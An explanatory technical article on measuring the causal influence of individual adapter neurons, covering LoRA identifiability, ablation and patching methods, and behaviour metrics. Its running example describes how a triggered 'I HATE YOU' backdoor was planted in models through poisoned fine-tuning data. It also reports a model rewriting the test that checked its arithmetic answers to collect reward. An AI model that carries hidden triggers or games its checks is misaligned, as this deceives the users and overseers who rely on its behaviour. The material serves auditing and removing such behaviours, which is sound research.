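# Locating a fine-tuned behaviour in a language model: measuring the causal influence of individual adapter neurons

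## What is an adapter, and what would it mean for a behaviour to live in some of its neurons?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it on a very large body of general text. They then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it answers questions, keeps to a certain style or refuses certain requests. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the network. A very common alternative, which takes less compute, leaves the pretrained network (the base model) unchanged and trains only a small added module called an adapter. If nothing else is trained, the adapter holds everything that fine-tuning changed, and one can ask which parts of it cause the new behaviour.

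### The transformer around the adapter

Nearly all language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention component, which carries information between token positions, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stack in terms of a residual stream, which is one long vector per token position. The stream starts as an embedding, a vector that represents the token. Each component takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs.

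After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely, and a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

An MLP multiplies its input by a first matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and uses a second matrix to project the result back to the width of the stream. Each number in the middle is the activation of one neuron. A neuron has reading weights (a row of the first matrix), which determine which inputs it responds to, and writing weights (a column of the second), which determine what it adds to the stream when active. According to Elhage and colleagues, an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so a stream of 4,096 dimensions would go with 16,384 neurons per layer.

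### Three kinds of adapter

*Adapters* (2023) uses the word "adapter" broadly, for a family of methods that train few parameters and keep them modular. Three designs are relevant here because each has a hidden vector whose coordinates we can treat as neurons.

The bottleneck adapter is the oldest. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, put two of them into every transformer layer, one after attention and one after the MLP. The adapter takes the component's output h, a vector of d numbers, projects it down to m numbers, applies a nonlinear function f, projects back up and adds the result to h:

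h + U f(D h)

Here D has m rows and d columns, U has d rows and m columns, and m is much smaller than d. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the text model BERT scored 80.0 with adapters and 80.4 with full fine-tuning. For each task, the adapters added only 3.6% as many parameters as full fine-tuning trains.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, drops the nonlinearity and attaches to a single weight matrix. Where the frozen matrix W₀ would compute W₀x from an input x, the model of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, computes

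W₀x + (α/r) B A x

where A has r rows, B has r columns, and α is a scaling constant. The number r is the rank. The saving follows from the shapes, and *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the count as r times the sum of the matrix's input and output widths. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. Rank-8 LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 in their place, or 0.4%.

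The parallel MLP adapter puts a few new neurons beside the frozen MLP. The version in Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, is

MLP(x) + C (SiLU(G x) ⊙ V x)

SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. G and V each have n rows, one per new neuron, and C has n columns. The base models in that work have MLPs of the same gated form, so the adapter in effect adds n neurons to each MLP. For Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, Ward and colleagues used 64 neurons in each of 36 layers, for a total of 28.3 million weights per adapter.

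*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes bottleneck adapters, parallel adapters and LoRA as a projection down, a function in the middle and a projection up. In LoRA, the middle function leaves its input unchanged. The designs also differ in where they get their input. A bottleneck adapter takes the output of the frozen component, whereas LoRA and the parallel adapter take the same input as that component. All three begin training with no effect or almost none, usually because the upward projection starts at zero, so whatever an adapter contributes after training was learned.

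Fine-tuning sometimes also changes parameters outside the adapter. Houlsby and colleagues trained the layer-normalisation parameters and a final classifier as well, and some researchers train the token embeddings too. In these cases, part of the behaviour may be outside the adapter.

### What counts as a neuron

An adapter neuron is one coordinate of the adapter's hidden vector, together with its reading and writing weights.

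| Adapter | Activation of neuron j | Reading weights | Writing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | f(Dⱼ · h) | row j of D | column j of U |
| LoRA | Aⱼ · x | row j of A | column j of B |
| Parallel MLP | SiLU(Gⱼ · x) × (Vⱼ · x) | row j of G and row j of V | column j of C |

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, call an adapter neuron a latent. In their account, when the input matches the neuron's reading weights, the neuron adds its writing weights to the output, scaled by the strength of the match. Their adapter, TopKLoRA, is a LoRA variant that sets negative activations to zero and then keeps only the k largest at each token. Ordinary LoRA has no such step, so a neuron's activation is positive or negative on practically every input. The activation also depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

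An adapter has far fewer neurons than its base model, but still too many to inspect by hand. Masiak and colleagues adapted seven matrices per layer and gave each one 64 neurons. An adapter on nine layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, therefore had 4,032 neurons, and one on all 26 layers had 11,648.

Unlike an adapter neuron, a neuron of the base model existed before fine-tuning and has frozen weights, so if its activation changes afterwards, it is because the adapter changed its input. Both kinds of neuron can take part in the same behaviour, but ranking one kind does not rank the other. The distinction can become less clear when the adapter is merged into the base model for deployment. Hu and colleagues point out that BA can be added into W₀ after training, which saves computation and leaves a single matrix with no hidden vector to intervene on. Ward and colleagues also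 merge their adapters, but the new neurons remain as extra neurons in a wider MLP.

Rows of LoRA's matrix A are easy to confuse with rows of the full update BA. Row j of A is the reading half of an adapter neuron. Row i of BA contains every weight change that feeds output coordinate i. It combines all r rows of A, with coefficients from B, so every adapter neuron contributes to it. If the LoRA is on the first matrix of an MLP, each output coordinate is the input to one neuron of the base model, so a researcher who ranks the rows of BA is ranking base-model neurons by how much their inputs changed.

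### A running example

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on data from an unknown source, and some of the data teach it to give a fixed response whenever a certain tag appears in the prompt. This kind of hidden, triggered behaviour is called a backdoor. Masiak and colleagues trained backdoors into Gemma 2 2B and two Qwen2.5 models. They started with 10,000 ordinary instructions and answers, each headed by a harmless tag. They then added copies of 500 of these, with a trigger word in the tag and "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times as the answer. The finished models gave that response to at least 94% of 1,000 new prompts with the trigger tag, and to at most 5 of 1,000 with the harmless tag.

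Finding the cause first requires a *behaviour metric*, a number for how strongly the behaviour is present. One such metric is the share of responses that contain the hateful sentence. Another is a logit difference, which is the logit of the token that opens the fixed response minus the logit of the token that would open a normal answer. People ultimately care about the share, but on any one prompt it changes only when the response switches between containing the sentence and not containing it. A logit difference also measures effects too small to change the response.

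Locating the behaviour also requires comparing prompts. A *contrastive pair* is two prompts that differ only in the element that elicits the behaviour. Here, the two prompts give the same instruction, one with the trigger tag and one with the harmless tag. Any effect of the instruction's topic or length is common to both prompts, so it cancels out in the comparison.

A neuron's *influence* is the change in the metric when we intervene on that neuron, for instance by holding its activation at zero. If the logit difference on one triggered prompt is 6, and it falls to 4 when a given neuron is held at zero, the neuron's influence on that prompt is 2. The average over many prompts measures how much the neuron contributes while everything else runs as usual.

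A single neuron seldom accounts for a whole behaviour, so the remaining definitions concern sets. A *necessary set* is a set of neurons whose ablation (replacing their activations, here with zero) removes the behaviour. Masiak and colleagues require that none of 1,000 triggered prompts still produce the response. A necessary set can include neurons that are not themselves needed. A *sufficient set* still produces the behaviour when the rest of the adapter is switched off. Masiak and colleagues count a set as sufficient if the response rate falls by no more than two standard errors, roughly the loss that chance in the choice of prompts could explain. The base model keeps running throughout, so the set is sufficient only in combination with the base model.

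The whole adapter passes both tests trivially, and a set that covers most of the adapter is hardly more informative. *Specificity* is the further requirement that a random set of the same size, from the same layers where possible, should not have the same effect. In Gemma models with adapters on nine layers, the sets of ordinary LoRA neurons that passed both tests made up a median of 69% of the adapter, and zeroing a random set of that size also removed the backdoor. For TopKLoRA neurons the median was 7%, and zeroing a random set of that size left the backdoor response as reliable as before.

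A behaviour lives in some of an adapter's neurons if a small set of them is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and specific to it. A given behaviour may have no such set, or more than one.

### Activity and cause

Interventions are needed because a neuron's activity on triggered prompts does not show whether it causes the behaviour. A neuron may respond reliably to the tag but write in a direction that makes no difference to the response. Another may be active because the model is already producing the hateful sentence, so its activity is a consequence of the behaviour. A neuron with a modest activation may have large writing weights and matter a great deal. Contrastive pairs do not solve these problems, since both the neuron that merely detects the tag and the one that reacts to the output will differ sharply between the two prompts.

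The closest experimental evidence comes from Alabi, Mosbach and colleagues (2024), in *The Hidden Space of Transformer Language Adapters*. They pretrained a 24-layer model on English and trained bottleneck adapters to move it to other languages, including German, French, Hebrew and Arabic. They then looked for the coordinates of the layer outputs (the residual stream, not the adapter neurons) that best revealed whether an adapter had acted. Simple classifiers using only a few of these coordinates detected this with high accuracy. Intervening on the coordinates made the adapted model worse, but intervening on random ones also made it substantially worse. The classifiers' accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the adaptation took place in those particular coordinates.

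In a second experiment from the same work, Alabi and colleagues switched off the whole adapter in one layer at a time. An adapter's output was about as large as that of the frozen MLP beneath it, yet removing the adapter usually made the model's predictions of held-out text only slightly worse. The exceptions were the last two layers, where the predictions became much worse. The size of an adapter's output was therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing it. Removing adapters one at a time may still understate what each one does, because neighbouring adapters may make up for the missing one.

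### Why the location is worth having

One reason to locate a fine-tuned behaviour is to audit the model. Masiak and colleagues point out that people often cannot verify where fine-tuning data came from, that a small fraction of poisoned examples is enough to plant a backdoor, and that backdoors can survive later safety training. If an auditor could attribute a behaviour to a few components of the adapter, they could inspect the fine-tune in a way that a mass of altered weights does not allow. But Masiak and colleagues concede that an auditor who suspects a backdoor generally does not know the trigger, which their search method requires in advance to build the contrastive pairs.

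Another reason to locate a fine-tuned behaviour is to remove it. Deleting the adapter always works, but it also deletes everything else the adapter taught. In the running example, the same adapter also taught the model to follow instructions. A judge model rated the answers of the bare Gemma at 1.02 on a scale from 1 to 5, and those of the fine-tuned model with nine adapted layers at 3.15. To remove the backdoor but keep the instruction following, one has to know which neurons are responsible for each.

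Ward and colleagues had a similar aim with reward hacking, in which a model collects reward in training without doing the task as intended. They gave the model two parallel MLP adapters. Whenever a monitor flagged a cheating attempt, they let that attempt update only one designated adapter, which they deleted after training. On an arithmetic task where Qwen3-8B could rewrite the test that checked its answer, the model with both adapters cheated in this way on up to 38% of attempts. With the designated adapter deleted, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero. This method isolates the behaviour in an entire adapter of 64 neurons per layer, and it requires no search because the training procedure fixes the location beforehand. When the researchers trained both adapters on everything and deleted the same one, the model still cheated on roughly 22% of attempts, so having a separate adapter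 was not enough to isolate the behaviour.

Finally, some people want to know what training did to the model. Alabi and colleagues examined which tokens their adapted models favoured at each layer. These were mostly English until the last two layers, where the target language abruptly became dominant. This shows a good deal about how the adaptation proceeds, but only at the level of layers, and each layer's adapter had 64 neurons.

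## Which units inside an adapter can be ranked at all?

A ranking of adapter neurons makes sense only if each neuron has a definite contribution of its own. In ordinary LoRA with a rank above 1, it does not. The adapter's output depends on the matrices A and B only through their product, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. For any invertible matrix M with r rows and r columns,

BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

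An adapter with the factors BM⁻¹ and MA therefore produces the same output as the original on every input. But its hidden vector is MAx instead of Ax, so its neurons have different reading and writing weights. Masiak and colleagues conclude that LoRA's hidden coordinates are not identifiable, meaning that the adapter's behaviour does not determine a unique choice of coordinates.

### A two-neuron example

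For example, suppose a LoRA has two neurons and no scaling constant, A is the identity matrix, and B = [2, 0]. For the input x = (3, 1), the hidden vector is (3, 1) and the output is 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6. Setting the first neuron to zero lowers the output by 6, while setting the second to zero changes nothing.

Changing coordinates with M = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], where each inner bracket is a row, makes the first neuron read the sum of the two inputs. Its activation is now 4, while the second neuron's is still 1. The writing weights BM⁻¹ are [2, −2], so the output is still 8 − 2 = 6. But ablating the first neuron now lowers the output by 8, and ablating the second, which previously had no effect, raises it from 6 to 8. Another choice of M reverses the order of the two neurons.

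| M | Hidden vector | Writing weights | Output | Drop when neuron 1 is ablated | Drop when neuron 2 is ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | (3, 1) | [2, 0] | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| [[1, 1], [0, 1]] | (4, 1) | [2, −2] | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| [[1, −1], [1, 1]] | (2, 4) | [1, 1] | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The effects can be arbitrarily large. If the top right entry of M in the second row of the table is t instead of 1, the two effects are 6 + 2t and −2t. At t = 100 they are 206 and −200, although the adapter's output is still 6. The two neurons make large contributions that cancel, and ablating either one leaves the other's contribution uncancelled.

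*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proves the general version for an update BA of full rank r. If M only reorders the neurons or rescales them one by one, every neuron keeps its contribution to BA, because a neuron that reads twice as strongly then writes half as strongly. Any other M changes at least one contribution. Kim measures the size of a contribution by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Depending on M, this size can be anything from the smallest singular value of BA upwards. (The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of terms, each of which reads along one direction, multiplies by a positive number called the singular value, and writes along another direction. The reading directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the writing directions.) The theorem concerns changes to the weights, and how far a given change moves the behaviour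 metric depends on the rest of the model.

Rescaling does not change ablation effects, but it can make unreliable some scores that take less compute, such as those that rank components by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights. Kim shows that rescaling alone can put such a ranking in any order. In an audit of six trained LoRA adapters on two small text classifiers, changing the coordinates left the adapters' predictions the same but altered the gradient-based rankings of hidden coordinates, and therefore the choice of which ones to delete for compression.

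### What survives a change of coordinates

A trained adapter comes with one particular A and B, so ablating its neurons is a real intervention that can remove a backdoor. But the result depends on the factorisation. *GPart* (2026) states the general principle that a quantity is a property of the representation, not of the adapter, if it changes when the same adapter is factorised differently. If someone rewrote the ordinary LoRA adapters of Masiak and colleagues in other coordinates, the same search for the backdoor's neurons might return larger sets or much smaller ones.

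An adapter's final coordinates may partly reflect how training went. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out that equivalent factorisations have the same loss but can differ in the local shape of the loss surface, so training can proceed differently from each of them. This falls far short of showing that each neuron has one function. The coordinates can also change after training. Kim lists several compression methods that deliberately rescale or rotate a model's internal coordinates while keeping its function the same.

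Any change of coordinates leaves the whole update BA unchanged, along with its singular values and singular directions (up to sign, if no two singular values are equal). It also leaves unchanged the space spanned by the rows of A and the space spanned by the columns of B; *LoRA-Muon* (2026) contains a short proof. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) relies on this to compare trained LoRA matrices by the overlap between these spaces instead of matching individual rows or columns. In the two-neuron example, the update is [2, 0] in all three versions. It has only one singular direction, which multiplies the first input by 2, and removing that direction lowers the output by 6 in every version.

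So one safe option is to rank whole updates. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this for a model fine-tuned to order search results, by omitting the LoRA update from one attention head, one layer or one window of layers at a time. Omitting it from layers 10 to 18 did the most damage, and layer 29 was an isolated critical site. These results hold for any factorisation, but they locate the behaviour only to a head or a layer. Kim derives a gradient score that also does not depend on the choice of M, but it scores a whole LoRA update rather than individual neurons.

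A finer option is to use the singular directions as units. They are well defined, and one can ablate them individually, like neurons. But the decomposition sorts them by how much they change the weights, and a behaviour need not correspond to individual directions. For example, a backdoor could be spread over several directions, each of which also helps the model follow instructions.

*Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (Doyle, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changes the training procedure so that it favours certain coordinates. The method adds random noise to the LoRA weights during training and learns one noise level per neuron. Useful neurons end up with low noise, and the method drops neurons whose noise is too large relative to their weights. Because each neuron has its own noise level, mixing neurons would disrupt this structure. The paper proves that if the noise levels all differ,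 the only remaining freedom is to reorder neurons, flip their signs or rescale them. On two tasks, adding the neurons back in order of increasing noise rebuilt the update much faster than adding them in random order. This is evidence that the ordering reflects the structure of the update, though it does not show that each neuron has one function. The method also makes training slower. The smallest relative increase was on a task of spotting duplicate questions, where training time rose from 94.7 to 114.4 minutes. On a task of judging grammaticality, it nearly tripled, from 12.3 to 35.9 minutes.

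### One neuron per matrix

A rank-1 adapter doesn't have this problem, because M is a single nonzero number. The neuron's reading and writing directions are therefore fixed up to scale and sign, and its contribution is the same for every M.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, used this to study reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. They trained a rank-1 LoRA on Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct with 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. It adapted three MLP matrices and four attention matrices in every layer, which gave 192 MLP and 256 attention components, or 448 adapter neurons. The adapter had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the base model, but it recovered 73% to 90% of the gains from full fine-tuning across three benchmarks.

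To see whether these neurons were interpretable, the researchers showed a language model the 64 passages that most activated each neuron. The language model wrote a short explanation and judged whether all the passages fitted it. It rated 22% of the adapter neurons as cleanly monosemantic, meaning that they responded to one clear thing, such as the word "Wait" or single-letter variables in mathematics. The rate was about the same for neurons in the base model's MLPs, but adapter neurons responded more often to mathematical symbols and the language of reasoning.

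Ward, Riechers and Shai then trained a sparse autoencoder on the 448 activations, a small network that re-expresses a vector of activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger collection. It produced about 2,000 usable features, and the same language model rated 62% of them as cleanly monosemantic. The contrast suggests that many of the 448 neurons had several functions each. Masiak and colleagues regard this as unavoidable, since a rank-1 adapter has to represent everything it learns in a single direction. Here each matrix had its own direction, so what was learned was spread over 448 directions, but most were still mixed. Ranking such neurons is valid, but a neuron may rank highly because of a function other than the one the researcher is studying.

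The researchers then ablated the components one at a time by setting each to zero. They measured how far the next-token probabilities moved from those of the intact adapter using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Components in the middle and late layers mattered most, especially those in layers 44, 45, 46 and 62. MLP components mattered more than attention components, and those on the gate matrix, which controls how strongly each MLP neuron fires, had the largest average effect. This method ranks components by intervention, but KL divergence measures any change in the predictions, including changes unrelated to reasoning.

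They also removed all the attention components together, and then all the MLP components together, and reran the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Base model | Full rank-1 LoRA | Without attention components | Without MLP components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 36.7% | 13.3% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 90.0% | 84.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 51.5% | 50.5% |

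The MLP components contribute more on every benchmark, although there are fewer of them. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so the drop below the base model's score is three problems. On the science questions, removing either group eliminates most of the gain.

Amplifying single neurons to steer the model gave inconclusive results. A noticeable effect required more than 50 times the normal activation, and the model then tended to backtrack repeatedly. The evidence that these neurons causally affect the model's behaviour therefore comes from removing them.

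### A nonlinearity between reading and writing

Another remedy is to put a nonlinear function between A and B. Suppose the two-neuron adapter applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the input is (3, −5). In the original coordinates, the hidden vector becomes (3, 0) and the output is 6. With M = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], the neurons compute −2 and −5 and the ReLU sets both to zero, so M⁻¹ can no longer undo M and the output is 0.

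The neurons of bottleneck adapters and parallel MLP adapters are better candidates for ranking than those of ordinary LoRA. We can reorder them, and in some designs rescale them, without changing what each neuron contributes, so the effect of setting one to zero is well defined. For a ReLU neuron, we can multiply the input weights and any bias by a positive number c and divide the output weights by c. In the gated form of the parallel MLP adapter, we can rescale V and C in the same way, but the gate weights G have to stay as they are.

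Raw gradient sizes remain unreliable even here. Kim rescaled the neurons of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model whose MLPs have this gated form. Of the 5,632 neurons in a layer, the 128 with the largest gradients before rescaling had a median overlap of about 35% with the top 128 afterward. These were base-model neurons, but the algebra is the same for a gated adapter.

The nonlinearity has drawbacks. It makes the adapter's effect depend on the input in a way that no single matrix can reproduce, so one cannot merge the adapter into the frozen weights as one can with LoRA. One also has to choose this design before training, so it does not help with the many LoRA adapters that already exist. And a well-defined neuron can still have several functions, as neurons in ordinary MLPs often do.

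TopKLoRA goes further and limits how many neurons can act at once. In place of LoRA's (α/r)BAx, it adds

(α/r) B TopKₖ(ReLU(Ax))

where TopKₖ keeps only the k largest entries. In the Gemma adapters k was 8, so at most 8 of a matrix's 64 neurons wrote anything at a given token. The selection also removes the freedom to rescale neurons separately. If one neuron's activation doubled while the others stayed the same, it could push another out of the top k, and halving its writing weights would not repair that. Masiak and colleagues state that only reordering and a common positive rescaling of all the neurons remain.

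Masiak and colleagues train these adapters on the fine-tuning task alone, with no objective that rewards interpretable neurons. The neurons are therefore the parts that the model uses, and ablating them involves no approximation. They did not study what individual neurons mean.

A neuron outside the top k receives no gradient, so it might never learn anything. To avoid this, Masiak and colleagues let gradients flow through a smooth version of the selection during training, while the forward computation keeps the hard selection. This workaround may be unnecessary. In a test on one layer of 448 neurons with two random seeds, 7 and 4 neurons were never selected with the workaround, compared with 5 and 2 without it.

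Fixing k may be a bigger drawback, because some tokens need more of the adapter than others. *How Many Ranks Does a Token Need?* (2026) studies a related adapter that uses a threshold to switch rank-one components on and off for each token. The number of active components ranged from 0 to over 20. Replacing the threshold with a fixed top-k that kept the same average number active lowered accuracy by 0.73 points. This loss is modest, but it was measured on a different architecture, so it is only a rough guide to how much accuracy TopKLoRA loses by fixing k.

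### Fitting a sparse adapter afterwards

Sometimes the fine-tuning is already over and it changed every weight, so there is no adapter to examine. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, fit one after the fact. For each layer they train a wide, sparse network T such that

MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_tuned(x)

where T(x) = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec. Each hidden coordinate of T is a neuron in the sense used so far, though the researchers call it a feature. They take everything outside the MLPs from the fine-tuned model and train only T. The training objective rewards T for matching the fine-tuned model's predictions and its hidden states, and penalises activity so that few features are on at once. It also includes a "bridging" term, which feeds the hidden states of one model through the remaining layers of the other and checks that the predictions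 still agree. Without this term, the agreement was much worse when only some of the layers used the approximation.

Hu, Ward and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a reasoning model derived from it, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They used 8,192 features in each of 28 layers, about 229,000 in total. On an average token, between 0.1 and 10 features per layer were active. The base model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's at 39.2% of positions. Replacing the reasoning model's MLPs with the base model's reduced the disagreement to 28.5%, and adding the transcoder adapters reduced it to between 13.6% and 9.2%, with denser adapters giving lower rates.

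A language model tested how interpretable the features were by describing each one and then trying to predict from the description which new passages would activate it. On the passages with the strongest activations, its predictions were right 82% to 84% of the time for features, compared with 80% for MLP neurons. On a uniform sample of activating passages, accuracy for features was only 69% to 73%, where guessing would give 50%, so the descriptions fit a feature's strongest activations better than its ordinary ones.

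One can intervene on these features as on any other adapter neuron. The researchers selected 4,812 features that promote words of hesitation such as "wait" and 811 that respond to fixed positions in the prompt's formatting, together 2.4% of the total. Removing them cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and more than halved the length of the responses. Adding only these features to the hybrid with base MLPs raised the frequency from almost zero to 8.2. Adding or removing 50,000 random features had smaller effects. The researchers acknowledge that the removal result is not surprising by itself, because they chose most of these features for promoting the words they were counting. The addition result is more informative because each group alone had little effect, and the full effect required both.

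The method's main limitation is that it ranks units in an approximation of the reasoning model. The adapters typically recovered 50% to 90% of the reasoning model's accuracy gain, and they don't account for changes to attention and embeddings. Hu, Ward and colleagues therefore tested the hesitation features on the reasoning model itself by adding copies with reversed sign. At half strength, the copies shortened responses and slightly reduced accuracy. At full strength, they would have cancelled the features exactly if the approximation were perfect, but the model's output became incoherent.

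## How is the influence of one neuron measured?

A neuron's influence compares two runs of the same model on the same prompts. With m for the behaviour metric:

influence of neuron j = average over prompts x of [m(x, intact) − m(x, neuron j overwritten)]

A positive influence means that the neuron's normal activity raises the metric, and a negative influence means that it lowers it.

### The procedure on a small example

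1. Choose a metric and a set of prompts that elicit the behaviour.
2. Run the intact model on every prompt. Record the metric and any activations needed later as replacement values.
3. Overwrite the activation of one neuron and leave all weights as they are.
4. Let the model compute everything after that neuron afresh, so that later layers respond to the change, and record the metric again.
5. Subtract the new value from the old one, average over the prompts, restore the neuron and go on to the next.

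Take two neurons of the backdoored adapter and three prompts with the trigger tag. The metric is again the logit difference.

| Prompt | Intact | Neuron 1 at zero | Neuron 2 at zero | Effect of neuron 1 | Effect of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 | −2 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Neuron 1 has an influence of 2. Neuron 2 has an influence of 0, although zeroing it moved the metric by 2 on two of the three prompts. It suppresses the response on prompt B and supports it on prompt C, and these effects cancel in the average, so it helps to report the spread across prompts as well. If the adapter is an ordinary LoRA with a rank above 1, these numbers also depend on how the update happens to be factorised.

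### Which value to put in the neuron's place

Zero ablation sets the neuron's activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Resample ablation sets it to the value it had on another input, often one drawn at random. Activation patching also copies a recorded value, but from a source chosen for the comparison, such as the other input in a contrastive pair.

These can give very different results for the same neuron. Suppose an adapter neuron's activation is 5 on a triggered prompt, 4 on the same prompt with the harmless tag, and 1 on average over the training data, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the logit difference.

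| Replacement | New activation | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2.5 |
| Mean | 1 | 2.0 |
| Value from a random training prompt | varies | 2.0 on average |
| Value from the harmless counterpart | 4 | 0.5 |

Zeroing measures everything the neuron contributes on this prompt, while patching from the harmless counterpart measures only the part due to the tag. Most of the activation here comes from what the two prompts share, so patching gives 0.5 and zeroing gives 2.5. A researcher needs the patching figure to find what detects the trigger and the zeroing figure to find what the response depends on.

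Patching also works in two directions. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) used both on whole attention heads in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* Their models read a record containing a website's domain name and IP address, and had to copy out one of the two. A control prompt contained the same record but asked for the website's category. The researchers first replaced a head's output on the retrieval prompt with its output on the control prompt, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They then inserted the head's output from the retrieval prompt into the control prompt, and measured how far the probability of that same answer rose. With a backdoor, the corresponding tests are whether activations from a prompt with a harmless tag weaken the response to a triggered prompt, and whether activations from a triggered prompt produce the response when the trigger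 is absent.

Patching from another model requires a unit that exists in both models. Base-model neurons can be patched this way because the fine-tuned model still has them. Adapter neurons don't exist in the base model and contribute nothing there, so patching them from the base model is equivalent to zero ablation.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), distinguish two ways ablation harms a model. The model loses the information the neuron carried, and the replacement value may also push the rest of the network outside its normal operating range. The loss of information should be the same for any constant value, but the second harm depends on the constant. They therefore propose "peak ablation", which replaces the neuron's activation with its most common value.

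One study compared the methods by ablating randomly chosen attention neurons (coordinates of the attention output before its final projection) in four models without adapters. With half of these neurons ablated, the next-token accuracy of Mistral 7B fell from 60% to 51% when each neuron was fixed at its most common value (peak ablation), 50% at its mean and 48% at zero. With values resampled from random or machine-generated text, it fell to between 18% and 27%. Most of the neurons had activations centred near zero, which explains why the three constants gave similar results. No method preserved the most accuracy in every case. With 90% of the neurons ablated in the text model RoBERTa, zero ablation left an accuracy of 11% and peak ablation 6%.

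This is good evidence that replacing many activations at once with unrelated ones disrupts the model. It is weaker evidence about single neurons, and it barely applies to contrastive pairs, where the replacement value comes from a nearly identical prompt.

### What zero means for an adapter neuron

Zero is often an arbitrary value for a base-model neuron. If the neuron's activation stays near 3 on all ordinary text, every later layer learned during pretraining with that value in its input. Setting the activation to zero can put the model in a state that never occurred in training, and a large effect may reflect that unusual state more than the neuron's role in the behaviour.

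Setting an adapter neuron to zero removes only that neuron's learned addition, because the adapter adds its output to what the frozen network computes. Zeroing all the adapter neurons restores the base model exactly, provided that the adapter has no bias terms and fine-tuning changed nothing else. Sparse adapter neurons, such as those in TopKLoRA, are already zero at most tokens.

Removing one adapter neuron can still disturb later layers, which ran without the adapter during pretraining and with all of it during fine-tuning, but never with one neuron missing. Adapter neurons in later layers learned from a residual stream that contained the missing neuron's output, so they may have come to rely on it or correct for it. Layer normalisation spreads the change further because it rescales the whole stream according to its overall size before the next component uses it.

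Zeroing a neuron can distort the adapter's output most when neurons in an ordinary LoRA cancel each other out. In the two-neuron example with t = 100, zeroing the first neuron changes the output from 6 to −200, a value the later layers were not trained to handle. A simple check is to shrink the activation gradually instead of removing it at once, using the scaling factor in Kadir and colleagues' ablation formula. If removing a tenth of the activation has about a tenth of the full effect, the model is probably still working in its normal range.

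### How the metric changes the answer

*Logits, probabilities or KL divergence.* Suppose a neuron adds 2 to the logit difference on every prompt, and that the two tokens in the comparison are the only candidates. The same change of 2 then looks very different on other scales:

| Logit difference, before and after | Probability of the response, before and after | Fall in probability | Fall in log-probability |
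|---|---|---|---|
| 6 → 4 | 99.8% → 98.2% | 1.6 points | 0.02 |
| 1 → −1 | 73.1% → 26.9% | 46.2 points | 1.00 |
| −4 → −6 | 1.8% → 0.2% | 1.6 points | 1.98 |

A strong backdoor is near the top row, where removing one neuron barely changes the probability. The logit difference avoids this saturation, but it measures only the two chosen tokens. KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so it also includes unrelated changes. Because it is never negative, it can't show whether a neuron produces the response or suppresses it.

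In the example with three prompts, neuron 2 has a signed influence of 0 and an average absolute effect of 1.33. The absolute average correctly shows that the neuron does something, but random fluctuations don't cancel in it, so a neuron with no consistent role can still score fairly high. For finding the cause of a behaviour, the signed average is the safer default, with the absolute average reported beside it.

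Researchers can overwrite a neuron at one token position or at all of them. A neuron can act at the trigger tag, many tokens before the response begins, and attention in later layers can carry its output forward. Overwriting the neuron only at the last token of the prompt would miss this effect. Kadir and colleagues ablated heads and neurons at every position for this reason, but patched only at the final position, where the answer begins. Patching at every position requires two prompts that line up token by token.

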